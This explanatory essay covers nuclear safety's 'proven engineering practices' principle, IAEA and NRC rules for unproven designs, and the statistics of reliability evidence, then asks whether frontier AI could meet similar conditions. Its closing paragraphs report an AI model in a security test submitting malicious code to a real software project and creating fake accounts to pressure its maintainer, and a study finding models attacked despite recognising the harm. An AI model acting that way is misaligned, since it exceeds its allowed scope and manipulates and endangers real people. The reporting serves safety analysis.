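# "Proven engineering practices" in nuclear safety and the problem of novel technology

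## What the principle says and how it treats unproven designs

The nuclear safety principle of "proven engineering practices" is that the people who design, build and run nuclear power plants should rely on methods that tests and use have shown to work, and that engineers have written down in approved codes and standards. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of experts that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), formulated the principle in 1988. The IAEA has since made it a formal design requirement and drafted a procedure for reactor designs that lack such a record. The procedure is also relevant to advanced artificial intelligence (AI), whose developers have no comparable body of proven practice, though it is an open question whether their systems could meet similar conditions.

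Codes and standards are published technical rules that engineers have agreed on and regulators accept, such as how thick to make the wall of a pressure vessel or how to inspect a weld. An unproven design is a design or feature for which proven practice is missing or does not clearly apply. IAEA drafters prefer the term "innovative technology".

### The advice of 1988 and 1999

The Chernobyl accident of April 1986, in which a fault in the reactor's design played a part, prompted INSAG to set out what makes a nuclear plant safe. INSAG wrote a summary report on the accident for the IAEA that year and followed it in 1988 with a general statement of safety principles, INSAG-3. The current text is the IAEA's *Basic Safety Principles for Nuclear Power Plants* (1999), usually called INSAG-12. It updates the 1988 statements, takes account of the safety improvements operators had made since, and sets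 out principles for future plants.

Neither edition is an IAEA safety standard. *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* (2012), an earlier edition of the IAEA's design standard, lists INSAG's reports among the agency's other safety publications, separately from the standards. Consistent with that status, INSAG wrote its principles in the present tense, describing what a good nuclear industry does rather than giving orders.

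Paragraph 68 of INSAG-12 states the principle that nuclear power technology rests on engineering practices that are "proven by testing and experience" and recorded in approved codes and standards. The next six paragraphs explain it. Designers work conservatively, leaving a margin between what a component will face and what it can bear. They use approved codes only after checking that each code suits the job, and they supplement or change it where it does not. Builders keep to well-established methods, and important components come from experienced and approved suppliers. Anyone who wants to depart from a manufacturing practice that has worked must first show that the alternative meets the requirements. The principle still applies after the plant has started up. When engineers repair or modify something, they check that the plant is back in a state the safety analysis covers, and they do a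 new analysis if the change raises a new safety question.

The principle allows novelty, although its first sentence, read alone, could suggest a ban. Every proven practice was once unproven, so a strict ban would have stopped nuclear engineering at its first reactor. Where an improvement over existing practice seems worthwhile, engineers may adopt it, provided they do so cautiously and carry out the necessary tests. For whole new types of plant, INSAG expected designers to build as far as possible on the experience of earlier plants, or else on research programmes and on prototypes "of an adequate size". A small model can behave well for reasons that disappear at larger scale, so a prototype counts as evidence only if it is big enough to show the behaviour in question.

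INSAG also discussed standardisation, the practice of building many plants to one design. Evidence about the design accumulates faster because each plant adds to a shared record, but any fault in the design is present in every plant.

Paragraph 7 concerns reactor types that did not yet exist. INSAG accepted that some of them might achieve the purpose of a principle through inherent features, so the principle's wording would not quite fit them. In such cases, it wanted close scrutiny of how far the design was based on proven technology. A new type of reactor may therefore depart from the wording of the principles, but its designers should then explain more fully why they are confident in it.

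### From advice to requirement

The IAEA publishes its safety standards in three tiers. The Safety Fundamentals state objectives and principles, the Safety Requirements use the verb "shall", and the Safety Guides use "should" and recommend ways of complying with the requirements. Even a "shall" has limited legal force. The IAEA explained in 2012 that the standards bind the agency in its own operations, and bind states only in operations that the agency assists. Regulating safety is otherwise a national responsibility, though many states have adopted the standards in their own rules.

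INSAG's principle now appears in the middle tier of the IAEA's safety standards, in the 2016 edition of *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants*, SSR-2/1 (Rev. 1). Requirement 9 is titled "Proven engineering practices", and two of its paragraphs are the most relevant here.

Under paragraph 4.14, equipment important to safety "shall preferably" have a design already "proven in equivalent applications". An equivalent application is an earlier use close enough in function, conditions and scale for its record to count as evidence. A pump may have run for decades in a chemical works, but most of that record would not apply to a reactor version that has to move hot liquid sodium through a radiation field. Where no equivalent application exists, the paragraph still allows equipment that is of high quality and whose technology has been qualified and tested. Qualification is the programme of analysis and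 tests that shows an item will do its safety job under the conditions it will meet.

Paragraph 4.16 applies when a designer introduces an unproven design or feature, or departs from an established practice. The designer must demonstrate safety through a supporting research programme, performance tests with specific acceptance criteria, or an examination of operating experience from other relevant applications. Operating experience is the record of how equipment has behaved in service. For whole reactors, engineers often count it in reactor-years, where one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. Whichever method the designer chooses, engineers must also test the new design adequately "to the extent practicable" before it enters service, and the operator must then monitor it in service to verify that the plant behaves as expected.

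Some parts of the wording are stricter than others. "Specific acceptance criteria" is strict because engineers must say what result would count as a failure. Monitoring whether a plant behaves "as expected" is also strict, because somebody must have written down an expectation precise enough to be proved wrong. "To the extent practicable" is looser. Engineers don't melt the core of a commercial reactor as a test, so they will always have to rely on analysis for some of the most important conditions.

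The IAEA's *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* (2026), a January work plan, provides for a full revision of the 2016 standard under the working name DS562. Requirement 9 may change in that revision but stands as it is until then.

### The draft procedure for innovative technology

Paragraph 4.16 specifies what a designer is to show but gives little detail on how. The IAEA has drafted a guide to fill this gap, *Safety Demonstration of Innovative Technology in Nuclear Power Plants* (working name DS537). The IAEA's *Draft standards posted for official comment by Member States* lists 1 August 2025 as the deadline for comments, and *In Entwicklung befindliche Safety Standards*, a list of pending standards from the German reactor-safety organisation GRS, still places the guide at step 8, the stage of member-state comment. The provisions described below are therefore proposals and may change. The draft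 states explicitly that it should not be read as weakening the existing requirements.

Paragraph 2.4 defines an innovation as a new type of structure, system or component, or a new mode of operation, that is relevant to safety and that nobody has used before, or not in this way. In addition, either proven engineering practices for it "are not fully defined", or people need to interpret the existing practices and standards and use judgement in applying them. The second condition widens the definition to include familiar technology in an unfamiliar setting, such as a sound industrial method that has never been used in a nuclear plant. The examples include new coolants and fuels, 3D-printed parts, remote operation and reactors on the sea floor, and four paragraphs cover AI systems inside plants. Innovations range from a modest evolution of an existing component to something with no nuclear precedent.

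The IAEA wants designers to begin by systematically identifying and documenting gaps in knowledge, covering the whole service life from manufacture to decommissioning and every mode of operation, including maintenance. They should look for new hazards, unfamiliar failure modes, gaps in the test and reliability data, and uncertainty about the limits of safe operation. They should also examine interfaces, because a new part can disrupt an old one that worked well with the part it replaced. An innovation that improves safety in one respect may create a problem in another, so the IAEA asks for an account of the drawbacks as well as the benefits.

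A research programme then tries to close the gaps with tests, prototypes and models. Tests should be repeatable and cover a range of conditions relevant to the innovation. A prototype should be similar enough to the final product to test the makers' claims about that product. Models should also give repeatable results, and should include the connections between the new technology and whatever it is attached to. Sometimes existing assessment methods do not fit a new design. For example, regulators have long analysed what happens when a reactor core melts, but the idea has no meaning in a reactor whose fuel is already liquid. Designers may then use another method if they can validate it against experiments, data or applicable operating experience.

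All this evidence has to apply to one version of the design. The drafters therefore want the safety assessment to refer to "a frozen system configuration", a documented version that no longer changes. If someone alters the design afterwards, the effect on the assessment has to be evaluated again. Otherwise a designer could test one version and build another, and the test results would gradually stop applying to what was built.

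Analysts then assess how much harm the remaining unknowns could cause. They vary the uncertain quantities in their calculations to see which of them matter, and look for cliff-edge effects, where a small change in conditions produces a sudden and much worse outcome. The requirements are strictest for accidents with a large or early release of radioactive material, which designers are supposed to "practically eliminate". If such a claim relies on an innovation, the designer has to show with high confidence either that the phenomena that could defeat it are physically impossible or that the margins are large enough to cover the uncertainty.

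Independent experts, who took no part in developing the design, review the result. The drafters acknowledge that when a technology is new, the vendor, the operator and the regulator may all lack people who understand it well enough to challenge it. They propose drawing on a range of organisations with related experience and collecting expert opinions in a way that limits bias. This is sensible, but it cannot supply expertise that does not yet exist, and the shortage is likely to be worst for the most novel technologies.

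If significant doubts remain, one way to compensate is to add redundant or diverse means of doing the same safety job. Redundancy means having a spare, and diversity means having a spare that works on a different principle. Diversity protects against common-cause failure, in which several supposedly independent safeguards fail through one shared fault. For example, two identical pumps with the same manufacturing defect offer less protection than they appear to. Designers are expected to investigate how susceptible their new equipment is to this kind of failure.

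The operator can also start carefully. Every plant has an operating envelope, the range of conditions within which its designers have shown it to be safe. For an innovative plant, the drafters suggest considering conservative operating limits, an extended commissioning phase or additional tests, and a design change if these are not enough. They also suggest extra monitoring of selected parameters to add to operating experience and check the models that predicted the technology's performance. Since the tight limits and extra instruments are there to deal with uncertainty, an operator would have grounds to ask to relax them as favorable data came in, though surprising data would be a reason to tighten them.

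The last possibility is refusal. Paragraph 3.11 almost certainly means that "the innovative technology is not to be implemented" unless vendor, operator and regulator are all convinced that the remaining uncertainties do not introduce an unacceptable risk. Because of a drafting slip, the literal wording would instead have them abandon an innovation once they were convinced that it posed no unacceptable risk. The applicant bears the burden of proof. The draft repeats a rule from the Safety Fundamentals that nobody may build or commission a facility before demonstrating to the regulator's satisfaction that the safety measures are adequate. Applicants usually do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use.

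### How strict to be

Regulators could not apply all of these steps in full to every new valve, so the IAEA uses a graded approach, in which the strictness of safety demands depends on the size of the possible harm and on how much is unknown. Designers of a very small reactor can reasonably ask for a lighter assessment because it holds less radioactive material. But the IAEA cautions that possible harm does not simply scale with the amount of material in the core, since designs differ in how well they retain it. It also cautions that large uncertainties may require more work from both the designer and the regulator than a conventional plant would.

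The graded approach can therefore support both less and more scrutiny of the same design. A developer with a small, novel reactor will stress its size, while a cautious regulator will stress its novelty. The drafters ask for an explicit list of the areas that deserve less scrutiny and those that deserve more, but they offer no formula for weighing size against novelty. They also want regulators to consider the combined significance of all the innovations in a plant, which may be greater than separate reviews of each would suggest.

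### The American rule

The United States has had its own version of these conditions for decades in 10 CFR 50.43(e), which, unlike the IAEA's texts, is binding law. It appears in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, under *Additional standards and provisions affecting class 103 licenses and certifications*. The regulation covers reactor designs that differ significantly from the water-cooled designs licensed before 1997, and designs that use "simplified, inherent, passive, or other innovative means" to achieve safety. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) will approve such a design only if the applicant takes one of two routes.

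On the first route, the applicant uses analysis, test programmes, experience or a combination of them to demonstrate the performance of each safety feature and to show that the features do not affect one another unacceptably. There must also be enough data to check the analytical tools over a sufficient range of normal operation, transients (temporary disturbances) and specified accident sequences, so the applicant cannot rely on a computer model that has not been tested against measurements. The second route is acceptable testing of a prototype plant over the same range of conditions. The NRC may then impose extra requirements on the prototype's site, safety features or operation to protect the public and the staff in case the test goes wrong. A newer set of licensing rules, in the eCFR's *Design requirements*, similarly permits evidence from analysis, test programmes, prototype testing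 and operating experience.

Section 50.43(e) is close in substance to the IAEA's paragraph 4.16. The main difference is that paragraph 4.16 covers both testing and monitoring in service, while 50.43(e) covers only what an applicant must show before approval.

In October 2026, after President Trump ordered it to speed up its reviews, the NRC finalised a provision that lets companies rely on demonstration reactors authorised by the Department of Energy or the Department of War (formerly Defense). The April proposal (NRC, 2026) would have listed a prior authorisation, together with successful testing, as a third option in paragraph (e). The final rule instead puts this option in a new paragraph (f) and requires applicants who use it to identify how the earlier authorisation satisfies paragraph (e). Applicants can therefore use another agency's approval as evidence, but they must still meet the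 existing test.

Applicants must also account for every difference between the demonstration reactor and the commercial one that could affect safety, including those "in design, site or hazards" (NRC, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). This again raises the question of whether the two applications are equivalent. It is less certain how strictly the NRC will examine these differences. Under the president's order, the commission should focus its review on risks from the new use and not revisit those the other department has already addressed. Reuters' *US nuclear power regulator allows applicants to include data from agency projects* (2026) mentions earlier criticism that the administration's orders, which also set an 18-month limit for approving new designs, were reducing the regulator's independence.

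### The conditions for accepting an unproven design

Together, these texts yield ten conditions. The IAEA's published standards already contain the second and ninth conditions, the duty to test before service in the third, and the burden of proof in the tenth. The rest come mainly from the draft guide, and partly from INSAG-12 and the American rule. Regulators use the graded approach to decide how strictly to apply each condition.

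1. The designer states exactly what is new, and lists what is not yet known about it, over the whole service life and in every mode of use.
2. The safety claim rests on a research programme, on tests with specific acceptance criteria, or on operating experience from an equivalent application.
3. Engineers test the design before it enters service, as far as is practicable, under both normal and accident conditions. Any prototype is large enough, and similar enough to the final product, for its results to carry over.
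4. The evidence refers to one frozen configuration, and a later change means a new look at the assessment.
5. Analysis shows that the safety margins can absorb the remaining uncertainty and that no cliff edge lies close by. Measured data support the methods of analysis, and the worst outcomes call for the highest confidence.
6. Where the performance of a new feature is in significant doubt, other safeguards can do its job, and they do not share its faults.
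7. Competent experts who took no part in the development review the safety case.
8. Where uncertainty remains, operation begins within conservative limits.
9. The operator monitors the design in service and compares its behaviour with what the designers predicted.
10. The applicant carries the burden of proof. If the remaining uncertainty could mean an unacceptable risk, the design does not go into service.

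## What testing and operating experience can prove

INSAG's phrase "proven by testing and experience" covers three kinds of support, which establish different things. The first is a record of use in which many items of the same kind have run for many years and few have failed. The second is testing, in which engineers create chosen conditions, including some that rarely occur in service, and observe the results. The third is an understanding of why the item works that lets engineers predict its behaviour in conditions nobody has yet observed.

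The case for a steel pressure vessel usually rests on operating experience, testing and theory. Similar vessels have held for decades. Before delivery, the maker fills the vessel with water and raises the pressure above anything it should meet in service. The theory of stress in metals explains why passing at the higher pressure is good evidence that the vessel will hold at lower ones. Without the theory, the test would show only that the vessel withstood that pressure once. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that this reasoning requires that the source of stress can be identified and that behaviour changes smoothly as the stress rises.

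A new design has no operating record of its own, so its designers have to rely on tests and understanding. However, even a long operating record proves less than one might expect.

### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose reactors of some kind have run for a total of n reactor-years without a severe accident, and each has the same constant rate of such accidents, λ per year. The probability of this record is e^(−λn). The conventional 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which that probability is 5%. Solving e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λ = 2.996/n, or roughly 3/n. The true rate may be far lower, but nobody can tell that from the record alone.

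| Reactor-years without a severe accident | 95% upper bound on the yearly rate |
|---|---|
| 440 | about 1 in 150 |
| 8,700 | about 3.4 in 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

INSAG-12 gives the world total as 8,700 reactor-years. INSAG's target for existing plants is severe core damage less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and future plants should do ten times better. Even with no severe core damage anywhere, the world record would have been too short to demonstrate the first target by a factor of more than three, and the second by a factor of more than thirty. *Nuclear Energy* (Ahearne, Bennett and colleagues, 2001) counts 438 reactors worldwide, which would take almost 700 years to accumulate the 300,000 reactor-years needed to demonstrate the second target.

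A reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, and the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986. In the IAEA's *The Safety of Nuclear Power* (1992), INSAG counted one severe accident in about 5,000 reactor-years. It excluded Chernobyl because it considered only reactors that use water both to cool the core and to slow the neutrons. INSAG judged this record "acceptably close" to the target for existing plants. But one accident in 5,000 reactor-years is compatible with any true rate from about 1 in 100,000 reactor-years to about 1 in 1,000 (a 90% interval), so these plants could have been meeting the target for future reactors or missing the one for existing reactors by a factor of almost ten. INSAG conceded that the record was too short to confirm its separate target for accidents that require protective measures off the site.

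All these figures depend on the assumptions behind the formula. Reactors differ and age, so the rate varies between reactors and over time. Ahearne and colleagues mention that inspectors had recently found cracks around nozzles at some American plants, which engineers had not expected even after decades of operation. Accidents may not be independent. In 2011, one tsunami led to three core meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. The formula also assumes that future conditions will resemble past ones. Finally, someone has to decide which reactors to count, as INSAG did when it left out Chernobyl.

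In an undated statement on reactor safety, the NRC, the American regulator, called worldwide operating experience "much less than that needed to confirm our belief" that large accidents were improbable. The statement evidently predates Three Mile Island, since it reported that no fuel had overheated in a large commercial plant. American plants of this kind had then run for about 440 reactor-years without an accident that significantly affected the public. From the American record alone, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such accidents was about one in 150 reactor-years. The NRC added that it relied mainly on the judgement of skilled engineers and scientists, and that numerical risk assessment was not yet precise enough to do more than supplement that judgement.

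Such assessment has since become routine. Analysts trace each path from a first fault, such as a broken pipe, to a damaged core, and estimate the probability of every step. Pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to count the failures, so analysts can use records for a reactor's parts when there is no record for the whole reactor. However, Ahearne and colleagues put the uncertainty in the final figures at a factor of ten or more in either direction, and consider the method more useful for identifying which parts of a plant contribute most to safety.

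The analysis may also be wrong. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) gives an example with invented numbers. Suppose that 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability of at most one in ten million per flight, as their makers claim, while the other 10% have a probability of one in a hundred. A passenger on a new model, knowing nothing else, then faces a risk of up to about one in a thousand. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the safety analysis is mistaken, so refining the claimed figure further would hardly reduce it. A period of closely monitored operation without surprises is more useful because it makes it less likely that the model is one of those with a one-in-a-hundred accident probability. Strigini also recommends fallback arguments that would still limit the risk if the main claim failed.

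### The same limit in software

Software engineers faced an especially severe form of this problem. Software fails because of design faults rather than wear, and these faults can lie dormant until a particular combination of inputs triggers them.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to verify by testing alone that a system meets a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. They assumed a constant probability of failure for each input, which makes the required mean time to failure about ten billion hours. Engineers testing a single copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure. Testing ten thousand copies in parallel would reduce this to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought the budget for such systems would rarely cover more than ten.

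Debugging tends to remove the faults that cause frequent failures first and leave the rare ones, so it does not solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini show this with test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total running time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair may also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, so engineers need a further period of running without failure to gain confidence in the repaired program.

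Littlewood and Strigini derived a rule for someone who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability that the program will run for another t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and the same chance of a billion hours requires a billion hours of failure-free testing. An engineer can claim more by starting with a strong prior belief, but then most of the confidence comes from that belief rather than from the test.

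A good development method is one possible source of such a belief. But if a method has succeeded in all ten projects that used it, the expected probability of success in the eleventh is 11/12, again assuming no prior knowledge. This figure also assumes that the eleventh project is comparable with the first ten, and Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted measure of similarity between software products.

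Littlewood and Strigini reviewed their earlier work in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and considered its basic message still valid. Cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but the main doubt was now whether the simulated environment was realistic and whether the automatic checker could recognise a wrong answer. They rejected a single numerical limit for all software, because a protection system with a few lines of code may allow much stronger evidence than a national air traffic control system does. They also regretted that after twenty years, engineers had collected little hard evidence on how well recommended practices worked.

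### When earlier experience is not equivalent

The IAEA's design standard prefers equipment already proven in equivalent applications. The history of American reactors shows how quickly equivalence can be lost. The first commercial plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, started in 1957 with a capacity of 60 megawatts. According to Ahearne and colleagues, no plant built before 1963 exceeded 300 megawatts. The average size was 660 megawatts in 1965 and over 1,000 in 1970. Research could not keep pace, and engineers did much of the testing as part of designing the next plant, so new plants did not benefit from experience the industry would normally have gained first. Ahearne and colleagues call this pattern "build and learn" and note that builders of fossil-fuel plants did the same.

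Some of the earlier evidence did carry over, since a valve or a fuel rod may do much the same job in a large plant as in a small one. Heat removal is different, because a small enough reactor can cool itself without pumps and a large one generally cannot. A good record at 60 megawatts is therefore weak evidence about emergency cooling at 1,000 megawatts. Engineers have to judge separately for each safety function whether experience at one size applies to another. The rapid growth in plant size shows that utilities committed to larger plants before the relevant experience existed. It does not show that those plants were unsafe, and Ahearne and colleagues describe the American record after Three Mile Island as excellent.

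The Chernobyl reactor belonged to an established type, the RBMK-1000, but operating experience with that type was limited evidence of its safety. The start dates in the IAEA Bulletin (1996) imply that the Russian and Lithuanian units of the RBMK family alone had run for more than 50 reactor-years by April 1986. By the 3/n rule, even an accident-free record of that length would exclude only accident rates above about 6% a year. The actual record included accidents at Leningrad in 1975 and at Chernobyl's first unit in 1982, which had already pointed to weaknesses in the design.

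The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), INSAG's revised account of the disaster, explains the fault in the control rods. Each rod had a section that absorbed neutrons to slow the chain reaction and, below it, a length of graphite, which absorbs far fewer neutrons than water. When an operator pulled a rod all the way out, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water below it. The rods took 18 seconds to insert fully, and as they came down, the graphite first displaced this water, which sped up the reaction in the lower part of the core. In some conditions, an emergency shutdown, or scram, therefore briefly raised the reactor's power, an effect INSAG calls a "positive scram".

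Staff identified the effect at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983, and earlier tests at Chernobyl's third and fourth units had shown a slightly smaller one. The chief design engineer informed the other RBMK plants and promised changes, but made none. His organisation also announced limits on pulling rods fully out of the core, but never imposed them. Apparently many people believed that the conditions in which the effect would matter could never arise, but INSAG reports that they did, "in almost every detail", on 26 April 1986.

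The operators had taken the reactor outside the range of conditions for which its years of service provided evidence. They began an electrical test at 200 megawatts of heat instead of the planned 700, with nearly all the control rods withdrawn. No rule prohibited running below 700 megawatts. The core was 7 metres high and almost 12 across, so large that its upper and lower halves were behaving almost like separate reactors, and the operators had little or no experience of controlling it in that state.

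In the RBMK, extra steam in the core could increase the power, which produced more steam. Design documents listed the effect as negative, meaning that steam would reduce the power. Measurements that began with the first RBMK in 1973 showed that the effect was slightly negative with fresh fuel but strongly positive after the fuel had burned for some time and the staff had removed extra absorbers. Other effects kept the reactor stable in normal operation, so routine experience gave little sign of the danger. A successful start-up test with fresh fuel was also poor evidence of how the same reactor would behave a few years later.

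INSAG criticised the operators for changing the test procedure on the spot. It also thought the rods were probably a decisive factor in the explosion, though it was not certain that they triggered it. The relevant evidence was the rod tests at Ignalina and Chernobyl if the rods were the trigger, or the measurements made since 1973 if the steam effect was enough without them. Either way, engineers should have given that evidence more weight than the years of uneventful running at normal power.

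### Proof without a service record: the AP600

Engineers can sometimes build a strong case for a safety feature that no plant has ever used. One example is the emergency cooling system of the AP600, a 600-megawatt reactor that Westinghouse designed in the 1980s and 1990s. It works without pumps, using gravity, compressed gas and natural circulation, in which hot water rises and cold water sinks. Nuclear engineers generally prefer such passive features because they have fewer ways to break down.

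The forces that drive gravity-driven cooling systems are weak. A column of water ten metres high exerts a pressure of about one bar, whereas the reactor normally runs at about 155 bar. Water from an elevated tank therefore cannot enter the reactor until valves have released nearly all of that pressure. Even then, a little leftover steam pressure or slightly more friction than expected in the pipes could slow the flow or stop it. Gravity may not overcome such small errors in the designers' calculations, as a powerful pump would.

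Westinghouse tested the whole system in two scale models, with electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel. The SPES-2 facility in Piacenza, Italy, had the full height and pressure of the real plant but about 1/395 of its volume. The APEX facility at Oregon State University had a quarter of the height, about 1/192 of the volume, and much lower pressure. The NRC sponsored its own tests in Japan at the ROSA facility, which had the full height and pressure and about 1/30 of the volume. The experimenters simulated pipe breaks and other accidents and measured pressures, temperatures, flow rates and water levels. An important question was whether enough water would keep reaching the heated core.

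None of the models reproduced the plant exactly. A tall, thin model preserves the height that drives the flow, but it loses too much heat through its walls and allows too little sideways mixing. A shorter, wider model has more realistic proportions but a smaller driving force. Engineers therefore compared the measurements with predictions from the computer codes they intended to use for the full-size plant. If one set of physical equations predicts the results of several models, each unrealistic in a different way, engineers have good reason to trust it at full size.

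The NRC certified the AP600 design in 1999, but no utility ever built one, so its cooling system has no service record to compare with the predictions. Westinghouse then developed the larger AP1000 and had to show that the test results also applied at the new size. The first AP1000 started operating in China in 2018. Scale-model testing worked because engineers understand the physics of water and steam well and could list the conditions that mattered. Where they lack such an understanding, a test of a scale model shows only how that model behaved under the conditions tested.

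### Standard designs and shared faults

Standardisation builds up a shared record quickly, because fifty identical reactors produce fifty reactor-years of evidence every year. But if they all contain the same hidden fault, their records are not independent evidence about a rare condition that has not yet occurred at any of them, and any of the reactors may fail when it occurs.

The RBMK was an example. According to a Soviet commission whose findings the IAEA reprinted, nobody revised the reactor's original technical design for the later units, so the rod fault spread with every new plant. Standardisation also made the remedy easier to apply widely. INSAG was told that after 1986 Soviet engineers replaced the rods at the existing plants, cut the insertion time from 18 seconds to 12, and added a separate set of fast-acting rods.

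Using different designs reduces the risk of a common-cause failure but doesn't eliminate it. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Using several versions together improved reliability, but by much less than if the versions had failed independently. Inputs that were hard for one team tended to be hard for the others too.

INSAG-12 says that standard designs should evolve in small steps. If engineers change only a few features, most of the existing test and operating record still applies, and they can concentrate their tests on what is new. This works well for a pump or a pressure vessel, where a small design change usually causes a small change in behaviour. It is less reliable for software, where changing a single line can alter the response to inputs that the engineers never thought to test.

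## Whether advanced AI can meet the conditions for an unproven design

### AI as a component of a nuclear plant

Nuclear regulators have already had to consider AI as an unproven component of the plants they oversee. In its draft guide on innovative technology, the IAEA notes that AI is not yet widely used at nuclear plants and that experience with it is lacking. Under the draft, designers would have to show that an AI system's failures and limitations cannot stop the plant from performing its fundamental safety functions, which are controlling the chain reaction, removing heat and confining radioactive material. They would also have to show that AI does not reduce overall safety. If operators use input from an AI system during a safety action, the system must not keep them from acting in time.

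These provisions do not require anyone to prove that the AI gives correct answers, and at present nobody could. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the United States explain that no method exists for quantifying the probability that an AI component will fail. Most AI systems are also too complex for testing alone to give any significant assurance of their safety. The regulators therefore suggest relying on the architecture around the component, with conventional systems limiting its inputs and outputs.

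Engineers can apply this method without understanding the model. Suppose a learned model sets the flow of coolant through a pipe. Engineers first use ordinary analysis to find which flow rates are safe. They then put a conventional controller between the model and the valve, and the controller passes on only values within that range. The controller may also have to limit the rate of change, because the outputs of such models can oscillate. The settings that reach the valve may still be wasteful, but they will not be dangerous. The safety case rests on the controller, which existing standards cover.

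Adelard, a safety consultancy, recommends a similar approach in *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the UK regulator. Adelard thinks engineers are very unlikely to gain enough confidence in the AI component itself. One reason is that nobody can fully specify what the component should do. If engineers could state the right output for every input, they could probably write a conventional program instead. Another reason is that similar inputs can produce very different outputs, so two passed tests are weak evidence about the cases in between, unlike two pressure tests on a steel vessel.

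Limiting an AI system's outputs does not always limit the harm it can do. The Canadian, UK and US regulators give the example of an AI system that recommends less maintenance on a plant's turbine. It does not control the reactor, but the turbine may then trip more often, each time shutting down the reactor and putting needless demands on the safety systems. A human check can also fail, because people stop paying attention to a system that usually works. Adelard expects fully autonomous AI to be used only where it has no bearing on safety, or where something external restricts what it can do, as with a robot in an enclosed space.

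Regulators and companies from several countries studied a milder case, an AI system that looks for anomalies in a plant's operating data. According to the OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, they concluded that an AI system's ability to explain its output would not be enough for uses with high safety implications, and they still wanted several independent layers of protection. They also called for standards for verifying AI, which suggests that the industry still lacks adequate ones.

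### Specifying what a frontier model should do

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, is much harder to enclose in this way. One model serves many purposes, and users increasingly run it as an agent that carries out long tasks with software tools. Its outputs include code, messages to strangers and commands to other machines, and nobody can list in advance which are safe. Confidence in such an agent therefore depends more on the model itself, and on how far its developers can meet the conditions for an unproven design.

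Conditions 1 and 2 require designers to state what is new and unknown about a design and to test it against specific acceptance criteria. Both are difficult without a clear statement of what the design should do. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how engineers of critical systems such as aircraft flight controls produce this statement. The engineers describe the environment, set out what the system must do in it, look for hazards, write safety requirements, and check that the requirements deal with every hazard. They specify how the system will work only after these steps, and then verify the finished product and assemble the safety case.

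Checking that the requirements are right has proved harder than checking that the product meets them. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that the system met its requirements. They trace the failures to the requirements themselves, as in the Boeing 737 crashes, where the design did not deal with a fault in a single sensor. For frontier models, both checks are difficult. The developer does not know where customers will use the model, so it cannot fully analyse the environment and hazards, and nobody understands the model's learned behaviour well enough to verify it.

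Joshua Achiam, later OpenAI's head of mission alignment, argued on Twitter in 2021 and 2022 that AI developers should adopt the safety practices of other engineering fields. He wanted them to write a specification, however painful the work, and pictured "hundreds of pages of documentation" giving behaviours and error tolerances for each area of application. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who previously worked as a physicist at an engineering firm, answered him in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*

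Byrnes does not object to the practices themselves. His former colleagues knew exactly what a device had to do and in what environment. They had a model of how it worked, and they designed tests to produce measurements they could compare with the model, because a pass/fail result might hide something they had overlooked. But a sensor has to report one quantity at fixed intervals with limited noise, while artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a person's, might have to found and run a company. Nobody could have given Jeff Bezos a specification in 1994 for running a modern cloud computing business, because he and his employees had not yet invented it. Much of the economic value of such an AI would come from doing things its owners could not have specified.

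Developers could instead specify what the AI must not do, such as break the law. Byrnes replies that a capable AI held only to the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes, however long the list, and that nobody knows how to make an AI reliably follow the spirit of even one rule.

Current practice gives Achiam some support. A commenter on the post points out that developers of today's chatbots write very large specifications, which cover topics such as medical advice and requests for help with biological weapons, and extend them as the models improve. These documents at least give testers requirements to check the models against.

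An incident in July 2026 suggests that written rules are necessary but insufficient. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well models could retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the most serious case, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted. According to Cyber Daily, the testers had not thought they needed to forbid manipulating people, because the developers had already trained the models to behave well. Achiam's approach would have included a written rule against such manipulation.

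It might not have been enough. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran simulated versions of the test. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The paper reports similar results in models from other developers. A model can evidently state a rule's purpose correctly without acting on it, which is close to Byrnes's point about the spirit of a prohibition.

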